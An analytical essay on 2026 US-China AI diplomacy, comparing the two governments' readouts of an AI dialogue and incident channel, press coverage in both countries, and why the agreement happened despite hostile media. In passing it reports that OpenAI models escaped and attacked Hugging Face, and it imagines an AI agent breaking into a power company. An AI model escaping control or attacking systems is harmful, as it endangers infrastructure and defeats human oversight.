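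In the four months before the agreement, media in both countries carried accusations against the other side's AI industry or AI policy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that hostile coverage prevents agreements, because the agreement required almost no concessions from either government.

### Before 2026

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some politicians in the governing party. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate, but accepted no limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with AI companies on testing models before release.

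American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In their separate published summaries of the meeting, the Americans repeated their complaint about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese repeated their objection to American restrictions on Chinese technology. No second round followed.

The two governments found it easier to agree when they asked less of each other. At the United Nations in 2024, each backed a general resolution on AI that the other had proposed. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts. The public statement was useful, but neither country was known to be planning to give AI that control, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

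China also lacked a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up to test advanced models. In February 2025, Chinese institutions including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. The association is a network of existing institutions, not a government agency with its own power to test models, and its main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. In its Chinese name, "development" comes before *anquan*, the reverse of the English order. Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes in 2025.

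Western governments haven't negotiated with China on AI as a bloc. European governments have dealt with China separately from Washington, and sometimes more easily. The European Commission discussed AI with Chinese officials in Beijing in September 2023, and France and China issued a joint declaration on AI when Xi visited Paris in May 2024. At the 2025 Paris summit, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI together with France, Germany and the EU, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. Neither the declaration nor the statement limits what anyone may build.

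### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. The *South China Morning Post* article *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials saw the talks as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government can want talks for this reason even if it has little trust in the other side.

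Hostile press coverage over the summer did not end the talks. In June, party media complained of an "AI iron curtain" and of American smears. On 23 July, Xinhua and the English *Global Times* celebrated a Chinese model's part in cleaning up after OpenAI's escaped models. The next day, a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI, according to the business news site Yicai. The ministry seems to have treated the press dispute and the preparation of the talks as separate matters.

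On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent called the talks successful and told reporters that they had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, was just as positive, describing the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

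The Chinese Commerce Ministry later specified that the New York meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under" that mechanism. The headline of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) omits that qualification from its opening words, so a reader who stopped there would not have guessed that the Geneva talks had happened.

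Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. Judging by the headline of The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026), the leaders' public positions were far apart, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs. Trump said new guardrails might put American leadership at risk. The White House nevertheless published a fact sheet late on Friday night announcing the dialogue and the channel, and the Chinese government published its own summary on Saturday.

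### The two readouts

The table compares the parts of the two summaries on AI. It uses the wording as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and Xinhua's report of the Chinese side.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
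| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders are said to have agreed on | Artificial intelligence |
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication channel for AI-related incidents |
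| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Limits on developing AI | None announced | None announced |

The summaries differ only in what they call the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House claimed that Xi had accepted it. When a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about this on 26 September, the ministry politely avoided confirming or denying the claim. It said that China took the American position seriously and respected its wording, and that everyone could go on discussing the matter as the technology developed, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News*. The question, the answer and the Chinese summary all still use *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary term for AI.

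The difference may only reflect Trump's taste, but it might cause trouble later. If "super intelligence" has its usual meaning, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover hardly any incident so far, while one for "AI-related incidents" could cover a faulty hospital chatbot. Bessent has since spoken of serious incidents involving a country's "SI models", which sounds like the most advanced models of the day. If so, a common definition of an incident would solve the problem, whatever each government calls the technology.

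The Chinese government may also have its own reason to avoid the American term. Its plans for AI don't mention superintelligence, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could sound like talks between two countries that are both trying to build it.

### How the press reported the agreement

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) is four sentences long and marked "urgent". It covers the dialogue, the November round, the channel and the visit. It doesn't mention "super intelligence", American chip controls, or any doubt about how the channel will work. After a summer of articles about American failures and prejudice, state media presented the agreement without comment.

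The Associated Press's coverage was more detailed and less enthusiastic. Its report, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree* (2026), says twice that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and calls China's one-page statement "light on details". It presents the AI channel alongside other measures to prevent crises, including a planned memorandum on communication between the two militaries. It quotes Wang Zichen, an analyst at a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. The AP report, too, does not mention the argument over the name.

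Axios framed the agreement as part of the AI race. Berkowitz wrote that it mattered because Trump considers beating China the main thing in that race, and added that the pact acknowledges China as serious competition. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz also pointed out its biggest weakness, that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other, while Xinhua's coverage gave readers no reason to ask about either.

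The American reports were more skeptical and more informative, and Axios reported the agreement fairly even though it used the race frame. The headlines of the AP's report and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both described the channel with the word "safety", which doesn't appear in the phrases reported from either government. CBS attributed the claim about "super intelligence" to the White House. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, treated it as settled that both leaders had adopted the term, two days after the Foreign Ministry's evasive answer.

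Chinese media aimed at foreign audiences soon became more constructive. By 9 October, *China Daily* was reporting from a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, under the headline *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This is what one would expect if coverage follows policy. The change of tone was incomplete, since the Chinese ambassador was still using the phrase "iron curtain" at the end of September.

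### Did the November session take place?

According to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would "advance" the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them. China's public summary had listed neither subject.

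Reports differed on what would happen in Shenzhen. In a summary of the same speech, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to "a new Shenzhen dialogue", suggesting the session would take place there. Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that American officials would consult the Chinese side on "super intelligence" during the summit, and kept the term in quotation marks. But on 17 November, the day before the summit opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue.

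Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication about AI's safety risks and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout doesn't mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel, and reports nothing Trump said about AI. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

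The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Bessent counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

That claim is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments included in their readouts. The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. The two accounts could describe the same conversation, with Bessent applying a general principle to the military, or the Americans could have understood more than the Chinese meant.

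It is also unclear what the military understanding would change. Bessent said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, but humans already decide whether to start major operations. The harder cases are smaller ones, such as a drone that picks its own target during a battle, and whether the understanding covers them depends on what "major" means. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

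So the November session may have happened quietly in Shenzhen, the leaders' hour-long meeting may have replaced it, or it may have been postponed. Bessent's speech is some evidence for the first two possibilities. But neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting, a list of participants, or a rule for when to send an alert. The only reported result on AI is the military understanding, and only the American side has described it. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

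European coverage of the Shenzhen meeting was more favorable to Xi than to Trump. The Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) makes China look more cautious than the United States. That fairly reflects what the leaders said in public, but it doesn't show that China has accepted tighter limits, since Xi's call for human control didn't commit the Chinese government to anything specific either.

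As far as public descriptions show, the channel between the US and China doesn't include European governments. Those descriptions mention no obligation for either country to tell the EU, the UK or Germany if an American or Chinese model caused damage in Europe.

### Why did the two governments agree?

Four explanations are plausible, and they don't exclude one another.

The OpenAI incidents gave both governments a reason to want a warning system such as an incident channel. China's Ministry of State Security had complained about slow warnings three days before the New York talks. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on an incident channel in the talks before the summit.

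However, alarm over the incidents can't have caused Trump and Xi's decision to hold AI talks, which they made in May, about two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The incidents may still have affected what the two sides discussed. Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails also suggests that he, at least, wasn't very frightened.

The AI talks took place inside the trade talks, under the same two chief negotiators. The September summit also extended the trade truce by two months and continued work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods. The White House announced Chinese purchases of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal. Either government might have accepted the AI channel to help secure agreement on the rest of the package.

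There is no public evidence of such an exchange, though, and it's hard to see why either side would have made concessions for a channel they both wanted. Trade explains why senior officials were meeting regularly, and probably why a treasury secretary handles AI, but it doesn't explain much about the content of the talks. The trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the AI talks stop at the same time, the trade explanation will look more plausible.

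**The leaders' personal choice.** Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly, and quotes Trump telling Xi that while they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem." Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Leaders who like to be seen getting on well need something to announce, and each summit gave their officials a deadline.

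Warmth between the leaders didn't produce concessions on higher-stakes issues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. In the same interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent called a technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

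The channel requires little of either government. Neither has publicly promised to slow AI development, accept inspections or make its companies report anything, and each can apparently decide for itself which incidents are serious. Because both remain free to race to develop AI, neither had to trust the other before agreeing to the channel.

Even an agreement that requires little of either side can be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message could stop Chinese officials from treating the break-in as an attack. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined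 a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The best explanation for why the accusations in the press didn't prevent the agreement is that a warning channel required little of either side. That doesn't explain why they agreed in 2026, since a channel would have required just as little in 2024. The incidents and the series of summits explain the timing better. A reasonable guess is that the summits created the opportunity, officials chose the subject because of the incidents, and hardly anyone had a reason to object to an agreement that required so little.

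### How much can one agreement show?

The events of 2026 and the INF Treaty suggest that governments can reach agreements while their media are attacking each other. Hostile coverage may still make agreements harder to reach when they require governments to give up a lot, with little effect on less demanding ones.

Some invented numbers show why the September agreement can't decide between that modest claim and the claim that coverage has no effect at all. Suppose someone starts by considering all three claims equally likely. The second column gives the chance, under each claim, that the two governments would agree on a cheap channel despite hostile coverage:

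| Claim | Chance of a cheap agreement | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile coverage blocks any agreement | 10% | 33% | 8% |
| It blocks only costly agreements | 60% | 33% | 46% |
| It has no effect | 60% | 33% | 46% |

The agreement makes the first claim much less likely. It leaves the other two equally likely, because both predict equally well an agreement that requires governments to give up little. Only an attempt at an agreement that requires them to give up a lot could show which of the two is more likely.

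The case has other weaknesses as a test. All four possible causes were present at once, so nobody can tell whether the agreement would have happened without one of them. Friendlier coverage might have led to a channel with clear thresholds, or to one in July instead of September. Chinese and American reports on the Hugging Face attack both carried calls for cooperation, so the coverage wasn't uniformly hostile. Nobody has measured whether coverage in the two countries became more hostile between May and September.

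The earlier talks only slightly strengthen the view that summits and undemanding commitments help. The Lima statement of 2024 also came out of a leaders' meeting and required little of either government, while the Geneva talks had no leaders present and led to nothing further. But both took place under a different American president, with weaker AI, and before any incident like those of 2026.

An agreement to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as Bessent described, would be a somewhat harder test of whether press coverage matters, because it could reveal what each country's models can do and where they fail. EconoTimes reports that the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, and that he warns distrust could hinder even those. If the two governments reached an agreement while their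 newspapers were still trading accusations, the case that coverage hardly matters would be considerably stronger. If they failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the press contributed, for example from officials' later accounts of what they were afraid to be seen agreeing to.
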